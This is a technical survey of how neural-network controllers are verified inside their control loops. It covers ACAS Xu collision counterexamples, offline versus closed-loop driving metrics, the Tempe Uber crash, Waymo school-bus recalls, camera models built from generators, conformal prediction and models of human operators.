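ACAS Xu steers unmanned aircraft away from other aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advisory for each encounter in advance and stored the results in a table. *Reluplex* (2017) gives the table's size as more than 2 GB, and *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* gives the size of the 45 networks that imitate it as about 3 MB.

Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The system selects a network based on the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude, which has nine. The output is "clear of conflict" or a left or right turn, either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second).

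The Reluplex team wrote ten input-output properties for these networks in 2017, and developers have tested verifiers on them ever since. The 186 ACAS Xu instances at VNN-COMP consist of four properties checked on all 45 networks and six checked on one network each. Property 3, as quoted in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022), requires a turn "if the intruder is directly ahead and is moving towards the ownship". The ownship is the aircraft carrying the system, and the intruder is the other aircraft. Property 3 holds for 42 of the 45 networks. The other three run when the last advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will not reach the same altitude for about a minute or more, so a turn is less urgent.

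The formal version of property 3 covers much less than this wording suggests. It applies only when the aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 ft apart and both fly at close to 1,000 ft/s or faster. They will meet in less than a second, and even a strong turn moves the ownship only about 20 ft sideways in that time. A proof of property 3 is good evidence that a network learned this part of the table, but it is not evidence that the turn prevents a collision.

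### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran asked whether the aircraft can collide. They made the problem as easy as possible for the system by assuming that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows every advisory exactly and immediately. The aircraft start more than 60,760 ft (ten nautical miles) apart. A state is unsafe if the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 ft apart horizontally. The ownship may fly at any speed from 100 to 1,200 ft/s, and the intruder at any speed up to 1,200 ft/s.

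Earlier closed-loop studies of these networks computed reachable sets forwards, but Bak and Tran note that those studies covered only small sets of starting states. To cover all starting states, Bak and Tran changed the system slightly so that it rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before a network runs. The network then receives only a limited number of inputs, so the verifier can run it on each one instead of bounding the output of each layer. This works for a network of any size or type, as long as it has few inputs.

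They also worked backwards from the collision. A network can't be run in reverse, but the aircraft's motion can, once the advisory is known:

1. Divide the unsafe states into cells. A grid of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees gives 1,267,200 cells, counting the five possible last advisories and whether or not the aircraft were approaching each other in altitude.
2. Take a cell's last advisory as given and compute where the aircraft were one second earlier. This calculation is exact because the turn rate is constant during that second.
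3. Run the networks on every rounded state in the result, and keep only the states where one of them would have given that advisory.
4. Repeat from the remaining states until none are left or one lies beyond 60,760 ft.

If every cell runs out of earlier states, no allowed start leads to a collision, and the rounded system is safe. If a path leads back to an allowed start, Bak and Tran run the original system from that start, without rounding. If this run ends in a collision, they have a counterexample. Otherwise they make the grid finer and try again. They prove that this process eventually ends, either with a safety proof for the rounded system or with a collision in the original one.

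### Collisions within a minute

For the full range of speeds, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute. The original networks also failed in all four of these cases:

| Ownship speed | Intruder speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | The ownship turned as soon as the intruder came within range, but was too slow to get clear. |
| 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | The ownship was already clear of the intruder's path, and the system turned it back. |
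| 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | The system kept advising a right turn until the aircraft met. |
| 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | The advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. |

*Four counterexamples from Bak and Tran.*

In the second case the intruder approaches from behind. The system advises no turn for seven seconds, then right turns for 54 seconds, almost 90 degrees in total, and the aircraft come within 254 ft of each other. Without the system, they would have passed safely. Both aircraft are at the same altitude, so only five of the 45 networks are involved, and property 3 holds for all five. This is the same kind of failure as the fast braking car, but with trained networks. It is hard to think of a property that would have excluded it, because no single advisory is obviously wrong.

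The network may not have caused the failure in the first case. It advised a turn at the first opportunity, and Bak and Tran suggest that the system should start working at a longer range. Even a network that matched the table perfectly might fail here, in which case Christensen and colleagues' safety net, which makes the network agree with the table, would not help.

A check of the network alone could have caught the fourth case. Shortly before the collision, the intruder is directly behind the ownship, and its direction changes from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network receives two very different numbers. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision. An input-output property could require the same advisory for both numbers by comparing two runs of the network, which VNN-LIB 2.0 allows. None of the ten properties makes this comparison, and the need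 for it became clear from an analysis of the loop.

Some of these encounters are unlikely, such as the second, in which an intruder flying at about the speed of sound catches up with an aircraft doing 68 knots. The fourth is more worrying because the intruder is flying at 390 ft/s (about 230 knots), an ordinary speed for an aircraft.

Using a finer grid, Bak and Tran did prove that the rounded system had no collisions in part of the speed range, with the ownship at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. The proof covered 3.7 million cells and took 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. The safe range can't extend much lower, because one of the collisions they found occurred at 964 ft/s.

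### What random simulation missed

The networks' designers had tested them in 1.5 million simulated encounters that included sensor noise and realistic maneuvers. Near-collisions occurred with a probability of about one in 10,000, but the results did not show whether the noise or the system caused them. Bak and Tran repeated the test under their own ideal conditions, with starting states drawn evenly from the whole range. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations for aircraft at the same altitude and another 100 for aircraft approaching each other in altitude.

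At the same altitude, each batch of 1.5 million contained about 17 collisions on average. When the altitudes were converging, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. The collisions that did turn up were nearly all between a slow ownship and a very fast intruder. Working backwards exposed a much wider problem:

| Most extreme collision found | 150 million simulations | Backward analysis |
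|---|---|---|
| Fastest ownship, same altitude | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship, converging altitudes | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |
| Slowest intruder, same altitude | 928 ft/s | 390 ft/s |

Simulation can still estimate how often such encounters happen, which a counterexample can't. A regulator might reasonably accept a system that prevents thousands of collisions and causes one. But the usual measure of risk compares the number of near-collisions with and without the system, and Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure while causing new collisions.

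The networks that Bak and Tran studied imitate an early prototype of ACAS Xu, so the collisions need not occur in later versions. The safety proof holds only for the rounded system and checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft that approach head-on at a combined 2,000 ft/s cross the 1,000 ft danger zone in half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran say that known methods could cover the time between checks. Neither limit on the proof affects the counterexamples, which come from the original networks.

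The result depends heavily on the range of speeds analyzed. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, had already proved closed-loop safety for two simpler systems of their own, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. For HorizontalCAS, they fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 200 and 185 ft/s, and the analysis took 227 processor-hours. At the same fixed speeds, Bak and Tran proved the rounded ACAS Xu networks safe in 61 seconds. That closed-loop proof is correct, but the same system causes collisions at other speeds.

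### Do offline scores predict how a car drives?

Nobody has a complete specification for a network that drives a car from camera images, so developers rely on tests. An offline, or open-loop, test gives the network recorded scenes and scores the path it plans, often by comparing it with the path the human driver took. A closed-loop test lets the network drive in a simulator. The offline test has the same basic limitation as an input-output property, because the network's output never affects its next input. How well offline scores predict closed-loop driving therefore gives some indication of how much we can learn about the whole system by checking the network alone.

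Early results were discouraging. In 2018, Codevilla and colleagues warned that offline results may not explain how well a camera-based model drives. *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) cites this finding as a reason for testing in simulators. In 2023, Dauner and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between how well a method drove in closed loop and how far its path was from the human driver's. The method that ranked first offline in that year's nuPlan driving challenge performed poorly once it controlled the car. Another group matched the best offline scores on a popular benchmark with a small network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration, and no information about the road.

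Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, tested whether newer offline scores are better predictors. They collected published results for driving systems tested on both an offline benchmark and Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes. The newer offline benchmark, NAVSIM, checks a four-second planned path for collisions, departures from the drivable area and progress, among other things. Other traffic moves as it did in the recording, whatever the tested car does.

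| Offline measure | Systems | Rank correlation with closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human's path | 7 | −0.14 |
| NAVSIM total score | 8 | 0.90 |
| Progress along the route | 8 | 0.83 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 8 | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 8 | 0.59 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 8 | 0.45 |

*A correlation of 1 means the same ranking, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse ranking. For distance, where less is better, a useful measure would be close to −1. Wang and colleagues report −0.36 for it, but their data give −0.14. With seven systems, neither differs clearly from zero.*

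The correlation of 0.90 is a real improvement, but it is based on only eight systems. Newer systems also tend to be better at everything, which would produce some correlation by itself. The low correlation for collisions is harder to interpret because all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on that measure, so there is little difference between them to rank.

One system, SafeDrive, had the best offline scores for avoiding collisions, staying in the drivable area and keeping a safe time to collision. In closed-loop driving, it came fifth of eight and completed only 42% of routes without an infraction, compared with 70% for the best system. Wang and colleagues attribute this result to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful because, by their own description, the scoring rules used here count slow driving separately.

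A better formula can't remove some causes of the gap. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* explains that an offline test uses situations that a human driver got into, whereas a network in control faces situations that its own driving creates. If the car drifts slightly to the right, the next image may show a view that is missing from the recordings, and the network's next output may be worse. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats offline scores as "auxiliary indicators" because they cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover from them.

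Offline scores are more useful to a team improving a single design. Wang and colleagues cite work by Waymo in which offline error and closed-loop failures fell together, in a regular pattern, as a design received more data and computing power. The pattern did not hold across different designs.

If engineers choose a network's input set X from recorded drives, a proof about the network can be correct for every input in X and still leave out inputs that the car encounters because of the network's own steering. An invariant avoids this problem because it covers every state the control loop can enter.

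### Classifier errors that never cause a crash

A system can stay safe even if its network is often wrong, as with the slow braking car. Suppose the car now approaches an obstacle at 20 m/s. A classifier checks for obstacles every 0.1 s, at 60 m, 58 m, 56 m and so on. The car starts braking when the classifier reports an obstacle at 27 m or less, and keeps braking until it stops.

Errors in the 17 readings from 60 m down to 28 m make no difference, because the car would not brake yet anyway. But if the classifier misses the obstacle in the next reading, at 26 m, the car can't start braking until 24 m and hits it at 4 m/s. An accuracy score counts errors in all 18 readings equally, so it would rate a classifier that is wrong only at 26 m above one that is wrong in the other 17 readings, even though only the second stops the car in time.

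Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia's compositional falsification is designed to find classifier errors that can make the whole system unsafe. It first rules out every situation whose outcome the classifier can't change, without running the real classifier. This system-level analysis narrows down the situations in which the classifier needs testing. An unsuccessful search doesn't prove that the system is safe, though. The method also depends on a model of the car and its surroundings, so it can't find a dangerous situation that the model leaves out.

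### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the car's decisions from its data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

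| Seconds before impact | How the software labelled the pedestrian | Where it expected the pedestrian to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | no prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | unknown object | nowhere |
| 4.2 | vehicle | nowhere |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and unknown object | alternately along the next lane and nowhere |
| 2.6 | bicycle | nowhere |
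| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | into the car's lane |

The wrong labels were only part of the problem. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that the object was moving steadily across the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

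When the software finally detected the danger, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was concerned about false alarms. The software also limited braking to 7 m/s² and built it up gradually. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the pedestrian when the software detected the danger. If the brakes respond instantly, stopping takes about 27 m at 7 m/s², but about 21 m at the rate Tempe police found the car could achieve. The software therefore treated the collision as unavoidable, although the car could perhaps have avoided it. For unavoidable collisions, the software was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually instead of braking hard. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

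Verifying the classifier alone would have been of limited use. A steady label of "pedestrian" might have let the software predict the crossing from the pedestrian's speed. But verifying that the label stays steady would require defining the set of all sensor readings that show a person pushing a bicycle, which nobody can do. A robustness check might have found that the labels were unstable, but it would not have shown that the instability was dangerous.

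Engineers could have found the danger by analyzing the loop, even without a good classifier. They could have let the label change arbitrarily at every reading and checked whether the car could then hit someone crossing at walking pace. But their model would have had to include people crossing away from crosswalks. The designers had left such people out of the software and might have left them out of the model too. Written contracts could also have exposed the fault, because the path prediction needed stable labels and the classifier did not guarantee them.

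The strongest evidence is for a guard, in this case automatic emergency braking. Uber's car, a Volvo, came with such a system, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but the reduction in collisions was large. The NTSB found that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had increased the risk. It concluded that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's inadequate safety procedures contributed.

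### Waymo and the school buses

In a more recent failure, a change to one component made another behave unsafely. Waymo's robotaxis had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. After the update, robotaxis that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights sometimes drove on because the feature classified them as blocking the bus.

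Waymo gave this explanation to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. According to NHTSA, the federal investigation began after a robotaxi stopped, then drove around the front of a school bus and past its extended stop arm, near students who were getting off.

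Waymo did not say whether the new predictions were less accurate than the old ones. Even if they were more accurate on average, they could still have caused this behavior, so a test of the prediction component alone might well have missed the fault. The requirement on the whole car is easy to state: once it stops for a school bus, it must stay stopped until the lights go off and the stop arm folds in. A closed-loop simulation of a bus stop, repeated after each update, could have caught the fault.

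A contract could also have caught the problem, but only if somebody had written down what the older feature assumed about the predictions. With contracts, engineers can replace one component without rechecking the rest only if such assumptions are explicit. A guard could also have held the brakes while the lights were flashing, if it recognised the lights.

A later recall shows that it can be hard to attribute a failure to either the network or the system around it. In July 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. Better recognition would fix only the second fault. The update addressed both faults and also made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

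The school-bus violations continued after Waymo's update, and at least one had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a robotaxi that stopped for a bus picking up students in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. The robotaxi asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past. A check of the car's software would have missed this failure if it assumed that remote assistants give correct answers. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that federal regulators began to examine whether the update had worked in November 2026, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it was in place.

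## Can cameras and other sensors be included in a proof?

In the Tempe crash, the software misread its sensor data before it made any decision about braking. A proof about the loop x(k+1) = f(x(k), N(x(k))) leaves that step out, because it assumes that the network receives the true state. With a camera, the loop becomes

x(k+1) = f(x(k), N(P(x(k), e(k)))).

P stands for the camera, which turns the state into an image. e(k) covers everything else that affects the image, such as the light, the weather and dirt on the lens. Engineers can write down f for a car or an aircraft, but they have no equation for P. A proof that had to cover every possible image would always fail, because some arrangement of pixels will make almost any network steer off the road. The proof should cover only the images that could occur in a given state, but nobody knows how to define that set.

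Researchers therefore replace P with something they can analyze: a second network that imitates the camera, a limit on the error in the perceived state, or a three-dimensional model of the scene. The proof then applies to the replacement, so its value depends on how well the replacement matches the camera.

### A generator in place of the camera

The best-known test case, TaxiNet, is a small aircraft that uses a camera to steer down a runway as it taxis at 5 m/s. Its state is its distance p from the centre line, in metres, and its heading error θ, in degrees. The image from the wing camera is shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels, which gives 128 numbers. A network estimates p and θ from this image, and a rule sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

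Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with a generator, a network that produces pictures. They took 10,000 images of a 200 m stretch of runway from the flight simulator X-Plane and trained the generator until a second network could not reliably distinguish its pictures from the simulator's. The generator's inputs are p, θ and two extra numbers for variation that the state leaves out, such as where the dashes of the centre line fall in the picture. Most verifiers need plain ReLU networks, so the researchers then trained a simpler network, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to reproduce the generator's pictures.

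Joining this generator to the steering network gives one network with four inputs instead of 128, so ordinary closed-loop methods apply. Katz and colleagues divided the states into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle over each cell, and worked out which cells the aircraft could enter next. When the aircraft could start anywhere across the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, the computed set of reachable cells shrank to a region near the centre line within 16 s and then stopped changing, which makes it an invariant. The analysis could not rule out the aircraft leaving the runway from some starting positions near the edge with the nose pointing outwards.

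The proof covers only the generator's pictures, so the researchers checked how well these represent the simulator's images. They computed the distance from each training image to the nearest picture the generator can produce. Most were close, but the check used only training images, so it can't show how well the generator represents other stretches of runway, other weather or other times of day. The researchers also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs from ±1 to ±0.8, because pictures near the limits contained artifacts. This was sensible, but it makes the proof's input set depend partly on their judgement of what looks like a runway.

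### Larger images and several steps at once

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, traced much of the imprecision in this analysis to its use of separate ranges for the steering angle and the state. They first added the plant to the combined network to preserve the link between angle and state, then unrolled two control periods before rounding the result to whole cells. The final set for the taxiing aircraft fell from 661 cells with the earlier method to 383 with the first change and 240 with both. In their rerun, the earlier method took 22 s of taxiing time to settle, rather than 16 s.

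They also analyzed an emergency brake whose generator produces 24 times as many pixel values. Analyzing one control period at a time proved nothing, even for a car 60 m from the obstacle and almost stationary. Such a car moves at most 1.5 cm in a control period of 0.05 s, but the analysis rounds to whole cells, which are 0.6 m long. The computed car can therefore advance a full cell every period and reach the obstacle after about 100 periods. Analyzing three periods together proved 2,669 of the 10,000 cells safe. Simulations showed that another 3,463 were unsafe, which left 3,868 undecided. When the controller ran five times a second instead of 20, only 3.5% of the cells stayed undecided, although the car braked slightly worse.

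These proofs let the generator's four extra inputs vary by only ±0.01, so they may cover little variation in how the road looks at each distance. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) remove the extra inputs, so each state has exactly one picture. They train their generator to be most accurate on the pixels that affect the controller. Compared with a generator that has extra inputs, theirs made the computed safety margins 1.9 to 69 times narrower and produced pictures closer to the camera's. But one picture per state leaves out every change in lighting, so part of the extra precision comes from the proof covering fewer conditions.

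Their results also show how much cameras change the problem. In the ARCH-COMP runs with CLIPPER, most of the error came from the plant, but here the generator and the network together caused 67% to 78% of it on average. On a braking problem with four state variables, 56% of the starting states were still undecided after 800 s. The researchers say that their certificates hold only for the loop with the generator, and the "camera" that the generator imitates is itself a simulator.

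### The worst sequence of errors

A verifier can do without pictures if the controller acts on an estimate of the state. Call the error in that estimate v, and suppose it never exceeds a limit η. In the one-variable loop from earlier, the controller now pushes the *estimated* state halfway back to 0:

x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.5(x(k) + v(k)) = 0.5x(k) − 0.5v(k).

A reachable set of radius r therefore has radius 0.5r + 0.5η after one step. With η = 0.2 and a starting radius of 1, the radius falls to 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and so on, approaching 0.2. A better analysis of the plant could not lower this limit, because a constant error of 0.2 holds the state 0.2 away from 0.

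Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, applied this idea to the taxiing aircraft. They compute

V(x) = min over error sequences of ( min over time of ℓ(x(t)) ),

where ℓ is again positive only in safe states, here those on the runway. Unlike the value function for guards, V takes the steering rule as fixed and assumes the worst possible errors within the limit. If V is positive, no such errors can push the aircraft off the runway. The calculation works backwards in time on a grid of about a million states. Finding the worst error at each one is easy, because a larger error always turns the aircraft further in the same direction.

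The limits came from the errors that a network made on X-Plane images. For an aircraft that starts on the centre line and points straight ahead, the analysis showed that it stays on the runway for 20 s if the limits cover up to 99.68% of those errors, but can leave the runway if they cover 99.7%. The result depends on about two images in 10,000. Other settings of the steering rule were still safe at 99.7%, so the method is useful for choosing a controller even if the exact percentage isn't trusted.

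Katz and colleagues had proved that essentially the same steering rule guides the aircraft to the centre. Both results can be correct. The worst-case analysis allows the largest errors at every moment, in sequences that might never occur with a real camera, while the generator may never produce the pictures that cause the largest errors. Only more data about the actual camera could show which analysis is more accurate.

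The limit can vary. In a second case, a lunar rover's position error grows by 0.1 m for every second it drives without headlights. Lin and colleagues computed how long it can drive before it has to switch them on. They also ran 10,000 random trials from each state with the headlights off, but these trials missed many of the unsafe states that the worst-case analysis found.

### From one image to a whole run

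If the error limit covers 99.68% of images, each image has a probability p = 0.0032 of exceeding it. The safety proof no longer applies to a run with even one such image. If errors are independent, the probability that this happens at least once in n images is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Without independence, the probability can range from p, if all the large errors occur in the same runs, to np, if no run has more than one.

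| Images in the run | Lowest possible | Independent errors | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32% | 0.32% | 0.32% |
| 20 | 0.32% | 6.2% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 0.32% | 27% | 32% |
| 600 | 0.32% | 85% | 100% |

*The taxiing network processes one image per second, so 600 images last ten minutes.*

Real errors are rarely independent. Glare from a low sun spoils many images in a row, so for a given error rate, fewer runs are affected but those runs are more dangerous. One bad estimate hardly moves an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, but twenty in a row that err in the same direction may steer it onto the grass. The percentage of correct estimates is therefore a poor measure of a run's safety.

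### Limits that hold for whole runs

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, avoids the problem by treating each run as one observation. Engineers record N runs, note the largest perception error in each, and sort these numbers. To accept a failure probability of α, they use as the limit the number in position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and α = 5%, this is the 95th smallest. A new run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it exceeds the limit with a probability of at most 5%. The errors within a run can depend on each other in any way.

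Applying the method to each step separately works much worse, because the steps have to share α. If α is 5% and a run has 90 steps, each step gets 5%/90, or 1 in 1,800. With 1,500 recorded runs, the formula sets the limit at the 1,501st smallest of 1,500 numbers, so there is no finite limit.

One limit for the whole run can also be too loose, since errors are often large only in certain states. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) divides the states into regions, computes a limit for each, and splits α among the regions. In the one-variable loop, suppose the limit is 0.05 when x is within 0.4 of zero and 0.2 elsewhere. The reachable set then levels off at a radius of 0.05 instead of 0.2.

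They tested this on a simulated tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. Most of its large errors occur near the corner. They showed that, with a probability of at least 95%, the car stays about 21 cm from the walls for five seconds. Limits that vary with time instead of place gave 20 cm, so the gain was small. The gain was larger for a simulated car that climbs a hill using a camera. Its reachable sets shrank by about a fifth, but the verification took 256 hours instead of 48.

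The 95% applies to new runs that resemble the recorded ones, with similar starting states, the same controller and the same conditions. A retrained controller would take the car through different states, so the engineers would have to record new runs. The proof gives no information about the other 5% of runs, which do not necessarily end in crashes.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract assigns to each state x a set M(x) of acceptable readings. With R for an invariant, g for the controller and h for the whole perception system, including the camera, it has to meet two conditions:

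conformance: for all x in R and all conditions e in a stated range, h(x, e) is in M(x);

correctness: for all x in R and all y in M(x), f(x, g(y)) is in R.

The braking car's sensor contract has this form, with M(d) containing every reading within 1 m of d. A verifier can prove correctness, which involves only the plant and the controller. Conformance involves the camera, and Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) explain in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* that researchers check it on data, so the proof depends on an assumption that has been tested but not proved.

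Writing the assumption down is useful in itself. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) use contracts to work out the states and conditions in which an aircraft can land safely by camera. Their method can also identify conditions that might make the landing unsafe, such as a low sun. Pilots and engineers can check for that, but they can't check whether an image lies within a generator's range.

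Miao and colleagues use contracts while the car is driving. For each reading, their software works out every state that could have produced it and acts on the most dangerous one. For the braking car, this would have the same effect as the extra metre in the network's contract. They tried the method in 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios that had ended unsafely because of perception errors. It made 33 of them safe and lengthened the trips by only 2.8% on average. They attribute the other 12 failures to readings outside the contract, which they had learned from data. This shows that conformance, the condition without a proof, is the one most likely to break, but it doesn't tell us how often contracts fail in ordinary driving, because all the scenarios had originally ended unsafely.

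### Scenes built from geometry

For simple scenes, there is a formula for the image after all. In an ideal camera that points straight down the runway, a mark on the edge line appears

F · (w − p)/z

pixels to the side of the image's centre. Here F describes the lens, w is the distance from the centre line to the edge, and z is how far ahead the mark is. With F = 100 pixels, w = 10 m and z = 50 m, the mark is 20 pixels from the centre when p = 0 and 18 pixels when p = 1 m. A verifier can therefore confine it to a strip two pixels wide for all positions in between. Geng, Li and colleagues note that such methods work well for runways and lane markings but struggle in unstructured surroundings.

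Gaussian splatting could extend this to more complicated places. It represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs fitted to photographs, and an explicit formula computes the image from the blobs and the camera's position. In principle, a verifier can use the formula to bound every pixel over a range of camera positions, which *Abstract Rendering* (2025) aims to do. Unlike a generator trained on simulated images, a splatting model can represent one particular street. But a proof would cover that street only as it was when photographed. It would cover later changes, such as rain or a parked lorry, only if somebody added them to the model.

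### From the simulator to the runway

The taxiing and racing results come from simulated sensors, so they don't yet apply to any real runway or track. To apply them to one, engineers would need recordings from the real machine and an independent measurement of its true state, such as precise satellite positioning.

Geng, Li and colleagues suggest using such data to put a statistical limit on how far the real loop deviates from the loop with the generator. Suppose the recordings show that, with 99% probability, the real aircraft's distance from the centre line stays within 1 m of the prediction throughout a run. If a verifier then proves that the modelled aircraft never gets more than 9 m from the centre line, the real one stays within the runway's 10 m limit with at least 99% probability. This guarantee would hold even if many of the generator's pictures were poor.

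Guarantees with a much higher probability of holding need far more data. In conformal prediction, a failure probability of one in a million requires at least 999,999 recorded runs to give any finite limit. Those runs also have to come from the same conditions as future ones. If engineers recorded only on clear days, the guarantee doesn't cover fog, however many runs they have. A second sensor could detect some of these cases during operation and stop the aircraft, but the aircraft's safety would then depend on that safeguard working in fog.

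## Can people be included in a proof?

Many systems that contain a network also contain a person, such as a pilot who follows its advice or a driver who has to take over. With p(k) for what the person does at step k, the loop becomes

x(k+1) = f(x(k), N(x(k)), p(k)).

Nobody has an equation for p(k), so a verifier has to assume something about it. In one ARCH-COMP benchmark, a small change in that assumption reverses the result.

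### A pilot with three choices

VerticalCAS is a system that issues climb and descent advisories to a pilot when another aircraft comes near. One of nine small networks produces an advisory every second. In the benchmark, the pilot obeys at once but has some choice about how hard to accelerate. After a "do not descend" advisory, for example, the pilot may accelerate upwards at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is gravitational acceleration.

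The intruder starts 129 to 133 ft below the aircraft, which is descending towards it. The vertical distance between them has to stay above 100 ft for the next ten seconds, whatever accelerations the pilot chooses. Sasaki and colleagues let tools that cannot handle all the choices efficiently assume instead that the pilot always takes the middle value, or always takes the value that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder.

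| Initial climb rate | Always the middle value | Always the value that brings the aircraft closer |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 ft/s | proved | proved |
| −22.5 ft/s | proved | falsified |
| −25.5 ft/s | falsified | falsified |
| −28.5 ft/s | falsified | falsified |

*Results of CORA and CROWN-Reach, from Sasaki and colleagues. JuliaReach ran only the middle rule, with the same results.*

The margin at −22.5 ft/s is tiny. Suppose the aircraft starts 129 ft above the intruder and the networks advise against descending from the first second on. By the benchmark's equations, the distance falls to 102.8 ft if the pilot always accelerates at 7g/24, and to 97.7 ft if the pilot always accelerates at g/4.

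Neither rule covers every sequence of choices, which is what the specification requires. Three choices a second for ten seconds allow up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, and each rule selects only one for a given start. Because the pilot is allowed to make those choices, a failure under either rule violates the full specification, as happens at −22.5 ft/s and at both faster descents. The two proofs at −19.5 ft/s do not show that the system meets the full specification. A pilot who accelerates differently reaches a different state, where the networks may give different advice, so the choice that looks worst each second need not be the worst over ten seconds.

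A proof for all 59,049 sequences would still assume a pilot who reacts instantly. If the pilot continues to descend at 19.5 ft/s for one second, the distance drops from 129 ft to 109.5 ft. A second later it is about 95 ft, even at the strongest acceleration any advisory allows. One second of hesitation is thus enough to break the property at the only climb rate with two proofs. (The benchmark is strict here, since the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally.)

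VerticalCAS's designers had already included the pilot in a question about a single network. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues considered the two most extreme ways to obey an advisory for one second. They called the advisory "safeable" if a stronger or opposite advisory could still prevent a collision after that. They used Reluplex to search for inputs where a network gives an advisory that is not safeable although a safeable one exists. They found 3,957 such inputs in 42,032 queries, on larger networks than the benchmark's. The condition covers every pilot who obeys within those two extremes, but not one who hesitates or does the opposite.

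### Four models of a driver

Suppose a self-driving car travels at 20 m/s towards a stopped lorry and sounds an alarm 100 m before it, and the driver then has to brake. Whether this is safe depends on the model of the driver:

| Model | Assumption | Distance needed | Verdict at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | brakes at 8 m/s² after 1.5 s | 55 m | safe |
| Set of allowed actions | brakes at 5 to 8 m/s² within 2.5 s | 90 m | safe |
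| Probability model | 99% of drivers brake at 8 m/s² within 3.5 s | 95 m | safe with a probability of at least 99% |
| Worst-case opponent | does anything the pedals allow | no distance is enough | unsafe |

*The assumptions are invented for illustration.*

A fixed delay is the easiest model of a driver to verify, because it makes the driver one more predictable part of the plant. In this example the proof also covers anyone who brakes sooner. It doesn't cover a driver who isn't watching the road, like the operator in Tempe, or one who reacts quickly but presses the wrong pedal.

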